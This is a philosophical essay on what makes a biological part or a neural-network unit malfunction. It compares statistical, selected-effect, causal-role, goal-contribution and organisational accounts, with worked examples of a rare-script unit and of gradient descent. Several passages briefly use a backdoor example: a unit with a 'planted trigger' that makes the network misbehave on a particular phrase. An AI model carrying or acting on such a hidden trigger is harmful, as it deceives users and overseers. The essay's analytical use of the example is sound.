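Several philosophers think we can escape the dilemma by separating the occasions on which a part should act from the events that stop it from acting. Garson and Piccinini (2011), in *Functions and their Appropriate Rate of Performance*, keep the outline of Boorse's theory and add two conditions. A situation is appropriate for a function if it is a typical one in which the part contributes to survival or reproduction, and a rate is appropriate if it contributes adequately in those situations. A part is dysfunctional if it cannot perform its function at an appropriate rate in an appropriate situation.

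On this account, Carol's digestion isn't malfunctioning when she fasts, because it has nothing to contribute when her stomach is empty. A meal is a typical situation in which digestion contributes, and after she is poisoned, her digestive system can't respond to one. The poison explains why she can't digest food, but it doesn't change what counts as normal digestion.

The theory also suits the rare unit. Tokens of the script are a small share of all tokens but a very large share of those on which the unit helps, so they are typical in the relevant sense. The scrambled unit can't respond to them at an appropriate rate. However, the theory now relies on the word "adequate" to decide what frequencies were supposed to decide, and a commenter on the 2011 post remarked that "appropriate" is normative too. Garson and Piccinini later changed their definition of a function from a typical contribution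 to a non-negligible one, so that the size of the contribution matters more than how common it is. In *Teleological Functions*, Piccinini presents an account that covers artefacts as well as organisms, in which the proper rate is whatever rate serves the relevant goals in the circumstances.

Hausman replied to Kingma in 2011 that it may be normal for a part to lose an ability in a certain situation even though lacking that ability is not normal. A leg normally breaks if a car hits it hard enough, but a broken leg is not normal. On Hausman's view, health depends on what a part has the capacity to do, and a liver destroyed by paracetamol lacks capacities that most people's livers have.

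Hausman compares capacities by what he calls functional efficiency. One set of capacities is more efficient than another, relative to a goal, if it makes the system more likely to achieve it. The comparison assumes that the other parts are working adequately, which helps to locate a fault. For example, the pituitary gland releases a hormone that controls how much hormone the thyroid produces. Low thyroid output may therefore result from a fault in the pituitary, so a doctor has to judge how the thyroid responds to the signal it gets. Likewise, a unit that stays at zero on the rare script may be intact but receiving the wrong numbers from a damaged unit in an earlier layer.

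The goal is the non-statistical element here. Hausman also gives statistics a smaller part in setting the standard than he thinks Boorse does. Where ideal performance is readily attainable, as with teeth free of decay, it defines health even if few people have it. By that standard, the shared fault can count as pathological because uncorrupted copies of the file were easy to get. Glitch tokens may also count. GPT-NeoX and OLMo use the same tokenizer, but Land and Bartolo confirmed 10 of the 993 tokens they tested in GPT-NeoX as under-trained, compared with 178 in OLMo. They think GPT-NeoX has fewer partly because its developers trained the tokenizer and the model on the same data.

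Hausman admits that his definition is circular. An efficiency comparison assumes that the other parts are adequate, but deciding what is adequate requires comparing efficiency. He says pathologists start by assuming that statistically normal functioning is adequate, then revise that assumption as they learn more. This seems a reasonable way to start with a neural network too, as long as someone is able to revise the assumption.

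### Performance and competence

The distinction between what a part is doing and what it can do also matters for brains. Barack (2024), in *Context and Neural Function*, calls the two performance and competence. Neurons in MT, a visual area of the brain, signal the direction and speed of motion. When a monkey looks at a scene in which nothing moves, the area has no motion to signal, but it is still competent to signal motion.

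Barack adds that a part may be competent to do different things in different circumstances. He describes an experiment in which Reynolds and Berridge blocked certain signals in rats' nucleus accumbens, a region of the brain. At some sites, this made the rats eat and drink in quiet, home-like surroundings but behave fearfully in noisy ones. If a part's function had to be the same in every situation, these sites would seem to have contradictory functions.

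To avoid this, Barack separates a part's current circumstances from the circumstances in which it is supposed to perform its function. A site in a noisy cage is still competent to produce appetite in a quiet one. But if the noise had rewired the region so that the site could no longer produce appetite anywhere, the site would have lost that competence. Similarly, the rare unit is still competent to respond to its script while the network processes English text, whereas the scrambled unit lacks that competence even when the script appears.

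Performance is still evidence of competence. Barack says that enough failures may show that a part lacks an ability, as area MT's constant failure to signal touch shows that it isn't a touch area. But the failures must occur when there is something to respond to, so the rare unit's silence on a million English tokens is weaker evidence that it lacks an ability than its silence on two tokens in its script.

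Competence also needs a standard, because a part can do many things that are not its function. Barack does not endorse a particular theory of function, but suggests that the standard may come from evolution, development, learning or the brain's control of its own activity, none of which is a frequency.

### A table of every response

Kingma did not accept Hausman's reply. In 2016 she pointed out that pregnant women, compared with women in general, are less able to run or lift things, have partly suppressed immune systems and can store less urine. If health depends on how a person's present capacities compare with everyone else's, a healthy pregnancy seems to involve many diseases.

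Thorell's answer is to compare whole tables of responses. For each function of a part, the table lists what the part would do in every possible situation, including every state of the rest of the body. A heart's table might list how fast and how hard it beats at rest, during running, and so on. A woman who is not pregnant would have trouble running if she were pregnant, just as a pregnant woman does. The two women's tables can therefore be the same, even though their current situations correspond to different rows.

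Thorell then uses the tables to measure how well a part works. Hausman's definition only puts capacities in order, and the order can depend on the period of time. Thorell imagines two 20-year-olds, Astrid and Beatrice. Astrid's heart gives the better chance of surviving one more year, and Beatrice's the better chance of surviving twenty. To get a single figure, Thorell uses further life expectancy without special treatment. The steps are:

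1. Choose a standard organism for the patient's reference class. Among the sets of tables that are readily attainable for a significant share of the class in common environments, this is the set that gives the longest life expectancy.
2. Replace the standard organism's table for one function with the patient's table for that function.
3. Divide the life expectancy of the altered organism by that of the original.

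For example, Curt is 60 and has acute leukaemia, so his bone marrow can't make enough blood cells. If the standard organism could expect to live another 20 years, but only 0.2 years with Curt's marrow, the efficiency of his marrow is

0.2 ÷ 20 = 0.01

A result of 1 meets the standard. A part is pathological if its efficiency is at or below some cutoff. Thorell thinks this cutoff should be closer to 1 than to 0 but is otherwise a matter of convention.

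"Readily attainable" means that the person could have had those tables in circumstances not too different from the actual ones. In this sense, unscarred lungs are readily attainable for a lifelong smoker, although she can no longer get them back. So the standard need not be typical, and a condition that affects most of the class can still be a disease. But how different the circumstances may be is partly a matter of convention, as is what counts as a common environment or a significant share. Thorell also assumes, without arguing for it here, that suitable reference classes can be found.

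The tables work well for the paracetamol case, because a liver that has lost its cells would also do badly in ordinary situations. It is less clear how they apply to Carol's poison. Suppose it paralyses her digestion only while it is in her body. Thorell says Carol's table has changed, since it now shows no activity when she rests after a meal. But if the state of the body is part of the situation, the poison could be too. The standard organism's digestion would also stop in the row for "resting after a meal with this poison present", and Carol's would work in the row without it, so her table would match the standard. Thorell needs a further reason to say that pregnancy belongs to the situation while the poison changes the part. An engineer would have to make the same choice about a chip that forced a unit's output to zero only when the chip overheated.

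### Putting the unit into a reference network

Thorell's method is easier to apply to a network than to a person. A ReLU unit's weights and bias determine its activation for every set of inputs, so they contain its whole table. The engineer only has to copy them into the same position in a reference copy of the network, run both versions on the same text and compare their losses.

A complication that Thorell discusses for organisms also disappears when a transformer processes a fixed text. Two organs can each depend on the other, and after a substitution their tables may be incompatible. If one organ always matches the other's level, and the other always goes one unit higher, no pair of levels satisfies both tables. In a transformer, information moves only up through the layers and forward through the text, so a unit's activation on a token can't change the inputs that produced it.

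Suppose the reference copy has an average loss of 2.0 on ordinary tokens and 3.0 on tokens of the rare script. With the scrambled unit in place, its loss on the script rises to 3.5. The example ignores any harm the unit's stray activations might do elsewhere. Because a lower loss is better, efficiency here is the reference copy's loss divided by the loss after the substitution.

| Test text | Loss of reference copy | Loss with scrambled unit | Efficiency |
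|---|---|---|---|
| Usual mixture, with the script at 1 in 10,000 tokens | 2.00010 | 2.00015 | 0.99998 |
| Rare script only | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0.86 |

The table of responses and the damage are the same in both tests. On the usual mixture, though, no reasonable cutoff would classify the unit as faulty, even though it can no longer respond to its script at all. Thorell's original measure has the same weakness. It would count a liver as healthy even if the liver could no longer clear one extremely rare poison, because that loss would hardly shorten anyone's life expectancy. Conditioning on situations was meant to protect rarely used abilities, but averaging over the situations again gives those abilities almost no weight.

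An engineer could avoid this by testing each script separately or by weighting all scripts equally. Either would be sensible for a company that wanted its model to serve readers of every script. A company with no such readers might choose the usual mixture and ignore the damage. Statistics can measure how common each kind of text is, but not how much a failure on it should count.

A unit's rating also depends on how success is measured. If the engineer copied the planted trigger into a network that had never had one, the loss would barely change on ordinary text, where the phrase hardly ever appears, but it would rise on text that contains the phrase. The same unit would rate as highly efficient if the measure were how reliably the network misbehaves on the phrase.

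## Teleological accounts of malfunction in biology

Efficiency can only be measured against a goal, and frequencies don't provide one. Philosophers of biology have looked for the goal in a part's history and in what it contributes to the organism now. They call these accounts teleological because, under each one, a part malfunctions when it can't do what it is for.

### What earlier parts did

On the selected-effect account, a part's function comes from its history. Griffiths and Matthewson (2018), in *Evolution, dysfunction and disease*, take the core of the account from the philosopher Karen Neander, who wrote that functions are "effects for which traits were selected by natural selection". On her definition of malfunction, which Xabier Barandiaran quotes in *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, a part malfunctions when it can't do what natural selection favoured it for doing.

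Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, uses zebra stripes to show how an effect can help explain the thing that produces it. Stripes deter biting flies, which in the past helped striped zebras leave more offspring than zebras without stripes. This is part of the reason zebras have stripes today. Whether a trait has a function depends entirely on this kind of history, but its ability to perform that function depends on its present condition. A defect changes a part's condition but not its history, so a defective part keeps its function.

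Ruth Millikan's version, which Roloff (2023) explains in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?*, is more exact. Millikan begins with copying. One thing is a copy of another if it has certain features because the original had them, and would have had different features if the original had. A photocopy meets this condition. A child's left arm is not a copy of a parent's, because parents who both lost their left arms in childhood would still have a child with two arms. Genes are copies, and one of their functions is to build hearts that pump blood, so Millikan counts hearts as a family too, although no heart is a copy of another heart.

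Suppose that m is a member of such a family and that C is a characteristic of the family, such as a certain structure. Then m has the function F if:

1. Some of m's ancestors did F.
2. Within a group that included these ancestors and other things without C, having C went together with doing F, at least partly because C caused the ancestors to do F.
3. This correlation helps explain why m exists.

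Hearts with a certain structure pumped blood more often than hearts with other structures, so the genes for that structure spread. The conditions also rule out some processes that repeat themselves. The Earth's position and velocity this year produce the same position and velocity next year, which technically counts as copying, but they have no function because they were not selected over alternatives.

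### What sperm are for

Millikan's definition requires a past correlation, which can be positive even if success is extremely rare. The definition doesn't include how often members of the family perform F today.

Sperm are the standard example of something that rarely performs its function. Their function is to fertilise eggs, but a man releases many millions at a time and usually none of them does so. If normal operation were whatever most members of a type do, failing to fertilise an egg would be normal for sperm, and the rare success would be abnormal. Counting only the sperm that reach an egg doesn't help much, since an egg normally admits only one. On the selected-effect account, fertilising eggs is the function of sperm whatever their success rate, because sperm exist today as a result of the tiny minority of earlier sperm that fertilised eggs.

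Millikan distinguishes "Normal" from "normal" in the sense of statistically typical. A Normal condition is one that belongs in an explanation of how a part properly performs its function, however rarely that condition occurs. *Malfunction Defended* (Sullivan-Bissett, 2017) gives the example of sperm, which Normally fertilise eggs even though they do not typically do so.

A sperm that never fertilises an egg needn't be defective. Schwartz mentions a case from the psychologist Jerome Wakefield in which a few sperm can't swim towards the egg, although plenty of others can. Those few are dysfunctional, but sperm that swim well and arrive too late, or never come near an egg, are not. Neither group fertilises an egg, but a technician can tell them apart by checking under a microscope which ones swim.

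(In later work, Millikan doubts that much really malfunctions. She thinks that parts usually fail because conditions are not Normal, and that true malfunction is very rare if it happens at all. Someone who wants to fix a failure would still need to know whether to change the part or its surroundings.)

A whole type of part can also be rare without being defective. About 1% of male ruffs, a wading bird, look like females. Garson points out that these males' unusual features still have functions, and that natural selection can keep a trait rare, for example when it is an advantage only while few animals have it.

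### Parts that persist without being copied

Neurons don't have offspring, so if functions required copying, a connection that formed during an animal's life could have a function only indirectly, through the evolved mechanism that produced it. Garson's generalised version of the account removes this restriction by also letting a part gain a function when it does something that makes it last longer than its rivals.

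His example, which Roloff quotes, is an octopus with a neuron that responds to crabs. The neuron connects through one synapse to a cell that triggers attack and through another to a cell that triggers retreat. At first, the two responses are equally likely. The octopus attacks a crab, the crab hurts it, and pain signals weaken the attack synapse. The retreat synapse persists because it causes retreat, so causing retreat from crabs becomes its function. If the octopus then meets no crabs for a year, the synapse will go unused but will still have its function.

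Critics object that this account gives functions to too many things. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones because of their hardness, but resisting erosion isn't the function of their hardness, and a hard rock that erodes hasn't malfunctioned. Garson first replied that selection takes place in a population, whose members affect one another's chances of lasting or reproducing, whereas rocks scattered on a beach don't affect how fast the others erode.

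Neander then suggested the example of a pile of rocks that grind against one another in the waves, so that the harder ones wear down the softer. Garson answered that members of a population interact with many others, whereas a rock in a pile touches only its neighbours. His critics responded with the examples of a landslide and a rock tumbler, where each rock can hit many others.

Peter Schulte suggested adding a requirement of competition, in which one individual harms another's prospects by doing what improves its own. This excludes rocks, since a hard rock gains nothing by grinding down a soft one. Garson thinks this is close but too broad. An animal that fouls a pool while drinking from it harms the others by doing something that benefits itself, but it isn't competing with them. He also sees no reason to leave out cooperation. His revised definition requires a population of individuals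 of the same type whose use of a common resource affects one another's ability to use it. Mice that share a food supply meet this requirement, unlike rocks in a tumbler.

Garson's requirement that members of a population interact could look as if it were added only to exclude rocks. Pierrick Bourrat objects that biologists define populations in several ways, including as the members of a species in some region, such as the wolves of Idaho. Garson replies that an investigator chooses where a region ends, whereas animals affect one another regardless of anyone's choice, and he wants functions to be facts about the world that don't depend on our interests. He admits that his definition is slightly vague about how much interaction is enough.

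Roloff, who wrote before this revision, also objects that functions acquired through persistence explain less than functions acquired through copying and are marginal cases at best. Garson's new definition of a population doesn't address this objection.

The generalised account also allows a part to have conflicting functions. Garson accepts that evolution may have given antibodies the function of attacking foreign particles, while selection within one body gives some of them the function of attacking healthy tissue. A doctor who knows that a part is doing what selection favoured therefore still has to decide whether to intervene.

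To show that the octopus's quiet synapse was broken, a researcher would have to know why the synapse had outlasted its rival and then test whether the octopus retreated from a crab. If it didn't retreat, the researcher would also have to rule out a fault in its eyes or muscles. A laboratory that has recorded the animal's training could do this, but for most synapses in most brains, nobody has recorded which of their effects kept them in place.

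### Whether a broken part still belongs to its type

Historical accounts of function hold that a part keeps its function even when it can no longer perform it. Davies (2000), in *Malfunctions*, calls this claim a "persistent boast" and argues that these accounts make malfunction impossible.

Sullivan-Bissett reconstructs Davies's argument using peppered moths. Near Manchester, most of these moths had pale wings until soot blackened the trees in the nineteenth century. Birds could then see pale moths more easily, and dark moths became the majority. Davies distinguishes the generic type, here wing colour of any kind, from the selected functional type, here the dark colour that succeeded.

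A selected-effect theorist explains a function by saying that past instances of a trait did something useful, that this helped their owners reproduce, and that instances of the trait therefore exist today. Davies asks which type "the trait" refers to:

- If it means the generic type, the account gives functions to the wrong things. Pale wings would have the function of hiding moths on blackened trees.
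- If it means the selected functional type, an instance must have the successful property in order to belong. A part that lacks the property isn't a member of the type, so the type's standard of performance doesn't apply to it.

On the second reading, a heart that can't pump doesn't belong to the functional type "heart", so it can't be a defective member of that type.

Sullivan-Bissett replies that the argument covers fewer cases than Davies thinks. The historical conditions concern how an item came to exist, so the argument applies to defects present from birth but not to a heart that forms properly and is damaged later. To include items defective from birth, she proposes a type wider than Davies's functional type and narrower than his generic one. An item can belong to this type without being able to perform the function.

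Biologists classify many parts by descent. A bat's wing and a human arm are homologous, meaning that they derive from the same structure in a common ancestor, although only the wing is for flying. Griffiths, in *Cladistic Classification and Functional Explanation* (1994), explores classifying traits this way, just as many biologists classify species. If descent makes something a heart, a heart that has never pumped is still a heart, and its ancestors' success determines what it should be able to do.

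Alex Rosenberg and Neander doubt that descent and function can be fully separated. In *Are Homologies (SE or CR) Function Free?*, they argue that biologists often have to consider selected functions to judge what is homologous with what, and that function is part of what defines many homologous kinds. Even if they are right, Davies's conclusion doesn't follow. A kind can be defined partly by the functions of its past members, and a malformed heart still descends from those members through the genes that built it. Millikan's definition of a family explicitly allows for such cases by including items that a mechanism produced in an unsuccessful attempt to perform its function.

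Copies of a network file are a simpler case than hearts. If a number in the master file had been different, it would have been different in every copy, so the copies of a unit form a family in Millikan's sense. This does not settle whether training provides the selection she also requires.

### How much performance selection favours

Even after we decide that a part belongs to a type and has a function, we still have to decide how poorly it must perform to count as malfunctioning. Wakefield defines a disorder as a dysfunction that causes harm by the standards of the person's culture, and a dysfunction as a mechanism's inability to perform its natural function. Schwartz points out that "inability" can't mean complete inability, because a failing heart still pumps some blood. Wakefield therefore treats performance as dysfunctional when it falls outside the range that natural selection has favoured.

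Schwartz has two objections. First, Mr Smith acquired his condition and can't pass it on, so selection has neither favoured nor opposed it. Second, whether selection favours a variant depends on which other variants exist. He imagines five:

| Variant | Expected reproduction |
|---|---|
| A | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 |
| C | 1 |
| D | 2 |
| E | 5 |

The variants can be ranked by fitness, but the ranking doesn't show where normal function ends. Selection favours B, C, D and E over A, and it also favours E over all the rest. A does worst, but B also does badly, so someone who calls A pathological might also call B pathological, and then C. Schwartz asks whether A would become normal if a sixth variant appeared whose carriers never reproduced, since selection would then favour A by comparison.

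He contrasts this with his laser printer. Printers of one model might leave the factory printing from eight to twelve pages a minute. The manufacturer's specifications, the advertising and buyers' expectations help determine which speeds are acceptable, but natural selection involves none of these.

Griffiths and Matthewson concede that philosophers who defend selected-effects accounts of function have neglected the problem, but they think evolutionary biology can solve it. Selection can maintain several variants in one population, or produce organisms that develop differently in different environments. It also shapes how an organism divides limited resources among its parts, so the right level of performance for one part depends on the organism's age and circumstances. A heart can therefore function properly without being the best possible heart, and legs slower than Usain Bolt's aren't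 defective.

This is a reasonable research programme, but it doesn't by itself determine at what ejection fraction, between 50% and 20%, Mr Smith's heart became dysfunctional. To find that threshold, a biologist would need a model of the demands a stronger heart places on the rest of the body at his age and the benefits it provides. The problem is less serious for a part that has lost its ability completely, since zero performance will usually fall outside any range that selection favoured.

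### Finding out the history

The selected-effect account has a clear advantage over statistical ones when a fault is widespread. Griffiths and Matthewson point out that if every member of a population had a part that failed to do what selection favoured, the account would classify this as an epidemic of dysfunction. The account also needs no separately chosen reference class, because the relevant group is the lineage in which selection took place.

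To show that an inactive part is broken, a biologist must find out which effect of such parts selection favoured and then test whether this part can produce it. Kingma doubts that we can know enough about the past to do this. Griffiths and Matthewson reply that only fairly recent history matters, because most defenders of the account now base a trait's function on the selection that has maintained it, whatever first produced it. Northern Europeans, for example, lost much of their skin pigment because paler skin makes more vitamin D where there is little sunlight, and that selection pressure still operates. For many medically important parts, it is obvious how a failure would reduce survival or reproduction.

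Piccinini is more pessimistic in *Teleological Functions*, arguing that selection history is typically unknown and perhaps unknowable, especially in cognitive neuroscience. Both sides can be right, because a heart's history is much easier to infer than that of a small group of neurons. The history of a rarely used part is also harder to infer than a heart's, since biologists would have to reconstruct the few occasions when having the part made a difference.

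If those occasions stop arising, the part may eventually lose its function. Boorse asked how long pale wings keep the function of camouflage once the trees are black. Griffiths and Matthewson answer that functions change gradually and that vague boundaries are common in biology. An intact part that hasn't been useful for many generations may therefore have lost its function, rather than being broken or rarely used.

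If selection hasn't recently maintained the human appendix, the organ has no selected-effect function, yet appendicitis is plainly a disorder. Wakefield says the dysfunction lies in the inflamed tissues, not in the organ. Griffiths and Matthewson have some sympathy with this but find it rather ad hoc. Almost any structure contains tissues that can become inflamed, and appendicitis does seem to be a disorder of the appendix. They are willing to give up a few such intuitions if the theory explains enough elsewhere.

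New abilities pose the opposite problem for the selected-effect account. Dong and Piccinini's *Rethinking Biological Functions* describes a mutation that lets a bacterium digest a new sugar. The ability helps the bacterium immediately, but on this account it has no function until selection has acted on it, so it would not count as malfunctioning if it failed in the first generation.

### What a part does now

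In Robert Cummins's causal-role account (1975), a part's function is the causal role it plays in some capacity of the system that contains it. The account doesn't require the part to have a history, and researchers can choose any capacity that interests them. Griffiths and Matthewson mention that Jared Diamond even analysed plants and animals by what they contributed to colonial expansion.

Causal roles are comparatively easy to study, because a biologist can remove, block or stimulate a part and see what changes. But the results don't show what the part is supposed to do. Dong and Piccinini object that the causal-role account counts both transmitting signals and giving off heat as functions of neurons. Garson makes the same point about failure. An intact kneecap lets the leg extend, among other things. If an accident crushes it, then on a purely causal account we can say only that it now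 does different things. Likewise, an experiment might show that a quiet part currently contributes nothing, but that alone wouldn't show that it ought to contribute something.

In 2023 Brandon Conley proposed a way to add malfunction to the account. As Dong and Piccinini describe it, a part malfunctions if it fails to play the role that similar parts play in similar systems. A biologist can usually check this for a heart by finding out what other hearts do. But the proposal again depends on a comparison group, so it has difficulty with a fault that every member of the group shares.

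### Contributions to goals

Piccinini's goal-contribution account adds a standard by limiting functions to regular contributions to certain goals. For organisms, these goals are survival, development, reproduction and helping others. Requiring regularity excludes accidental benefits. For example, a headache could save someone's life by sending him to the pharmacy just before a bomb destroys his office, but this would not make saving lives a function of headaches. Piccinini considers it an advantage that the account also covers artefacts, because he can then compare nervous systems with computers on the same terms.

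The test for malfunction is still Garson and Piccinini's, which is whether a trait performs its function at an appropriate rate and in appropriate situations. This test doesn't depend on history, so the new sugar-digesting ability can malfunction from the start, provided it already makes a regular contribution.

Piccinini admits that his earlier account couldn't distinguish Kingma's poisoned stomach from one that is idle during exercise. He now considers tradeoffs between functions. An organism has limited resources, and exercise diverts blood from the stomach to the muscles, which need it more urgently. The poison stops digestion without freeing resources for a more urgent task. Piccinini concludes that there is a malfunction if a function is necessary now, isn't taking place, and hasn't given way to another function.

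Taken alone, that test is too broad. A swimmer trapped under water needs oxygen, his lungs aren't supplying it, and no other organ has taken their resources, yet his lungs may be sound. A defender of the account can exclude this case by saying that being under water isn't an appropriate situation for breathing, but must then explain why being poisoned isn't just an inappropriate situation for digesting. The natural answer is that the poison has changed the stomach, while the water has only kept air out of the lungs. That answer depends on how we separate a part from its situation, which was also the difficulty with Thorell's tables of responses.

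To show that an inactive organ is broken, a physiologist has to establish what it contributes, whether the organism needs that contribution now, and whether something more urgent has taken priority. This is ordinary physiology for a stomach, where blood flow can be measured, but it is much harder for a part whose contribution nobody has identified. For an artefact, one must also decide whose goals count, as was the case with the planted trigger.

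### Keeping the organism alive

On organisational accounts, the standard for malfunction comes from the organism itself. A living thing continually rebuilds and repairs its own parts, and each part depends on what others do. For example, a cell's membrane keeps the cell's chemicals together, and reactions among those chemicals produce the membrane. On this view, a part's function is to do what the other parts depend on it to do.

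The best-known organisational account of malfunction, by Cristian Saborido, Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, involves two levels of control. Suppose an animal in danger shifts from rest to flight, and its nervous system signals for more blood flow, but a coronary artery can't widen enough. On this account, the artery malfunctions because it works well enough at rest but can't adjust in response to the signal. Barandiaran objects that this leaves out obvious cases. An artery could become dangerously narrow while the animal is at rest, or the nervous system could fail to respond to danger.

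His alternative begins with a simple model of a cell. One variable is the amount of food coming in, and the other is the concentration of the chemicals that keep the cell going. When food is below about 4 in the model's units, the concentration falls to zero and the cell dies, however well stocked it was at the start. With more food, the cell can settle at a stable level, unless it starts out too depleted. This gives three regions:

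- In the viable region, the cell will survive if conditions stay as they are.
- In the precarious region, it is alive but will die unless something changes.
- In the terminal region, it is still alive but no change in the food supply can save it.

For every point in the precarious region, Barandiaran calculates the smallest steady change that would keep the cell from dying, such as the slowest sufficient increase in food. He calls the whole set of these required changes the normative field. A part works properly if its effects correlate positively with the field, meaning that they push in the required direction, and do so fast enough. Applied to an animal that is too cold, the possible outcomes are:

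| Barandiaran's term | Effect of the part | In a body that needs warming |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Right direction, fast enough | Warms it in time |
| Subfunctional | Right direction, too slow | Warms it too slowly |
| Malfunctional | Wrong direction, or random | Cools it, or warms and cools it haphazardly |
| Nonfunctional | None | Does nothing |

His "malfunctional" is narrower than malfunction in the general sense, which can take any of the last three forms.

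A nonfunctional part isn't necessarily defective. Barandiaran counts it as dysfunctional only if it has to operate and doesn't, or if other parts depend on its ability to operate and it can't. The second condition covers Boorse's uninjured haemophiliac, but it also means that observing the organism under favourable conditions won't reveal every defect.

When an organism is clearly in trouble, the part that has stopped working may not be the cause. In the model, a cell might starve because its uptake channels are too slow or because it doesn't swim towards food. Barandiaran proposes working backwards, varying each part within its physical limits to see which change would restore the cell. If the channels are the problem, the search continues. An inhibitor may be blocking them because the enzyme that normally removes it is missing. The failure then occurs in the channels, but the missing enzyme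 is its cause.

Another part may also hide a failure by compensating for it. When one kidney fails, the other grows and filters more blood, so the overall filtration rate can stay normal, and a doctor who measured only that rate could miss the failure for years. Barandiaran argues that the failed kidney is still dysfunctional because the extra work gradually scars the healthy one.

Barandiaran doesn't think this standard transfers directly to machines. In his view, artefacts have functions only because people design, use and repair them, whereas an organism's norms arise from its own activity. The scrambled unit resembles his malfunctional case because its activity is random with respect to the script. But a network doesn't die if the unit fails, so someone outside it has to specify what the unit's activity should correlate with.

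Applying his account to an organism requires a model of what keeps the organism alive and a test of the inactive part under conditions where the model implies that the part must act. This is manageable for body temperature because a researcher can cool an animal slightly and measure how quickly it warms up. No such model exists for most parts of most organisms, and testing a part that matters only in a rare emergency would also require a model of the emergency.

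## Whether training gives network components functions

Biologists can rarely recover the history that gave a small part of an animal its function, but the history of a neural network is much easier to study. Developers can save the weights at any stage of training, and Beckmann and Queloz point out in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that researchers can measure and repeat a language model's training in ways that aren't possible with a brain. If training is a form of selection, these records could show what a component is for. Its function would be the effect for which training shaped or kept it, and it would malfunction if it could no longer produce that effect when the occasion arose.

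### Three arguments for trained functions

Philosophers have mostly defended the idea that training gives network components functions to explain how a network's internal states could be about anything. A state that represents something must be able to misrepresent it, which would be impossible if it represented whatever caused it. But if some neurons have the function of detecting edges, they are in error when they fire and there is no edge.

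Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue most directly that training gives network components functions. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, they assess whether language models have beliefs and desires by testing the models against several theories of representation, one of which requires a history of selection. They argue that training provides this history, because weights that reduce the loss tend to persist, as traits that increase fitness do. On their view, a set of weights has the function of doing whatever it did to reduce the loss. They accept that mutations are random while training changes weights in a chosen direction, but they don't think this matters, because evolution and training both supply a goal and a difference between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. They also use selection to answer critics who say that a model trained only to predict words can't represent anything else.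 Tracking physics makes it easier to predict the words of a physics textbook, so training on words can select for tracking physics.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) are more cautious. They ask whether a model's states refer to things in the world or only seem to because people interpret them that way. They think it is unclear whether training is the kind of selection that gives states functions, but they note that on some prominent theories learning is enough. The model's immediate function is to predict the next token, which sets a standard for text but not for how the text relates to the world. For that, they turn to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and developers adjust the model towards answers that people would rank highly. Truthfulness is usually one of the criteria, so this training can give a model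 the further function of producing true statements.

Beckmann and Queloz need trained functions for a narrower purpose, which is to distinguish correct from incorrect applications of a concept. Some theories require this distinction for having a concept. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum activation, the responses described the model as the bridge. If the feature has the function of representing the bridge, this was an error and not just an unusual output. Beckmann and Queloz cite later work by Coelho Mollo and Millière (2025) for the claim that training is selection, and don't argue for it separately.

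These arguments mostly concern whole models or large sets of weights. A model may have the function of producing true statements without its three-hundredth unit having any function. To determine whether a unit has one, we have to look at what training does to a single weight.

### One step of training

Suppose the rare unit affects the output through a single weight, w. Its activation, a, is 2 on a token of its script, and w × a is the score that the network gives to another character of the script. The ideal score is 1, and the error is the square of the shortfall. (Language models use a different formula for the loss, but the procedure is the same.) If w starts at 0.3 and the step size is 0.05, one step of training goes as follows:

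score = 0.3 × 2 = 0.6

error = (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16

gradient = −2 × a × (1 − score) = −2 × 2 × 0.4 = −1.6

new w = 0.3 − (0.05 × −1.6) = 0.38

The score is now 0.76, and the error has fallen to about 0.058. The weight went up because a higher weight gave a lower error on this script. The arguments about whole models lacked this kind of fact about one weight and one effect.

Only tokens in the script can change the weight, which slows training but doesn't alter what training does. A billion tokens of text would still include about 100,000 tokens in the script.

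Nothing reproduced or competed in the calculation, which had one weight before the step and one after it. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) describes training as making small changes to the weights and checking whether they would have improved the score. The words "would have" mark a difference from evolution, in which the less successful variants actually existed. Zebras without stripes lived and left fewer offspring, but there was no weight of 0.22 competing with the weight of 0.38. The procedure calculated which direction would be better and moved the only weight there was.

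### Which kinds of selection training satisfies

The traditional selected-effect account requires copying, and developers do copy networks. A company might train ten networks, release the one with the lowest loss and delete the rest. The released copies would then descend from a network selected over nine others. But this process selects whole networks, so a useless unit in the selected network gets copied along with the useful ones. Scrambling the rare unit also hardly changes the average loss on ordinary text, so other differences between the networks would almost certainly decide which one was selected.

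Millikan's account, which Garson describes in his reply to Brandon Conley, offers another way to give network components functions. A thing has a direct function if it exists because earlier copies of it had a certain effect. If it then produces something else as a means to that effect, the product has a derived function, even if the product has no earlier copies. Conley uses this distinction to give functions to synapses, which don't reproduce. The same reasoning could apply to networks. Engineers keep reusing gradient descent because it produces networks that predict well, so the procedure has a direct function and the rare unit has a derived one. This is probably the best way to fit networks into the traditional account, although it makes the unit's function depend partly on why engineers keep using gradient descent.

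Garson's generalised account doesn't require copying, but it does require one thing to outlast or outreproduce others in a population whose members affect one another's access to a common resource. He thinks trial-and-error learning can qualify, as when a baby learns that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a quieter one. But gradient descent doesn't try out alternative values of a weight the way the baby tries out both cries.

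It is harder to decide whether the units in a layer form a population. With only the first unit, the weight would rise to 0.5, where the score is 1 and the error is zero. If there is a second unit whose activation on the script is also 2 and whose weight starts at zero, both weights get the same gradient and rise by the same amount, ending at about 0.4 and 0.1. Each unit has removed some of the error that would have strengthened the other. If the remaining error counts as a shared resource, the two units are competing for it.

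That may read "resource" too broadly. Gullies on a hillside also compete for water. A deep gully draws off water that would have deepened the others, and it may last longer as a result. Yet nobody thinks a gully has malfunctioned when it fills with silt. If units form a population because they share an error, Garson would need a further reason to exclude gullies.

Some theorists accept feedback-based learning as a source of functions whether or not it is selection. Gradient descent clearly meets this condition.

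| Version of the account | Where a part's function comes from | Does training qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional, direct functions | Earlier copies did better than rivals | Only when developers choose among whole networks |
| Traditional, derived functions | A mechanism with a direct function made the part as a means to its own effect | Plausibly |
| Garson's generalised account | The part outlasted others in a population that shared a resource | Only on a generous reading |
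| Learning from feedback | Feedback shaped the part because of its effect | Yes |

To judge a component, an engineer needs to know which of its effects on the error explain its present weights. That question is the same on both the derived and feedback versions, so the engineer doesn't have to settle whether training is really selection.

### Effects that training did not shape

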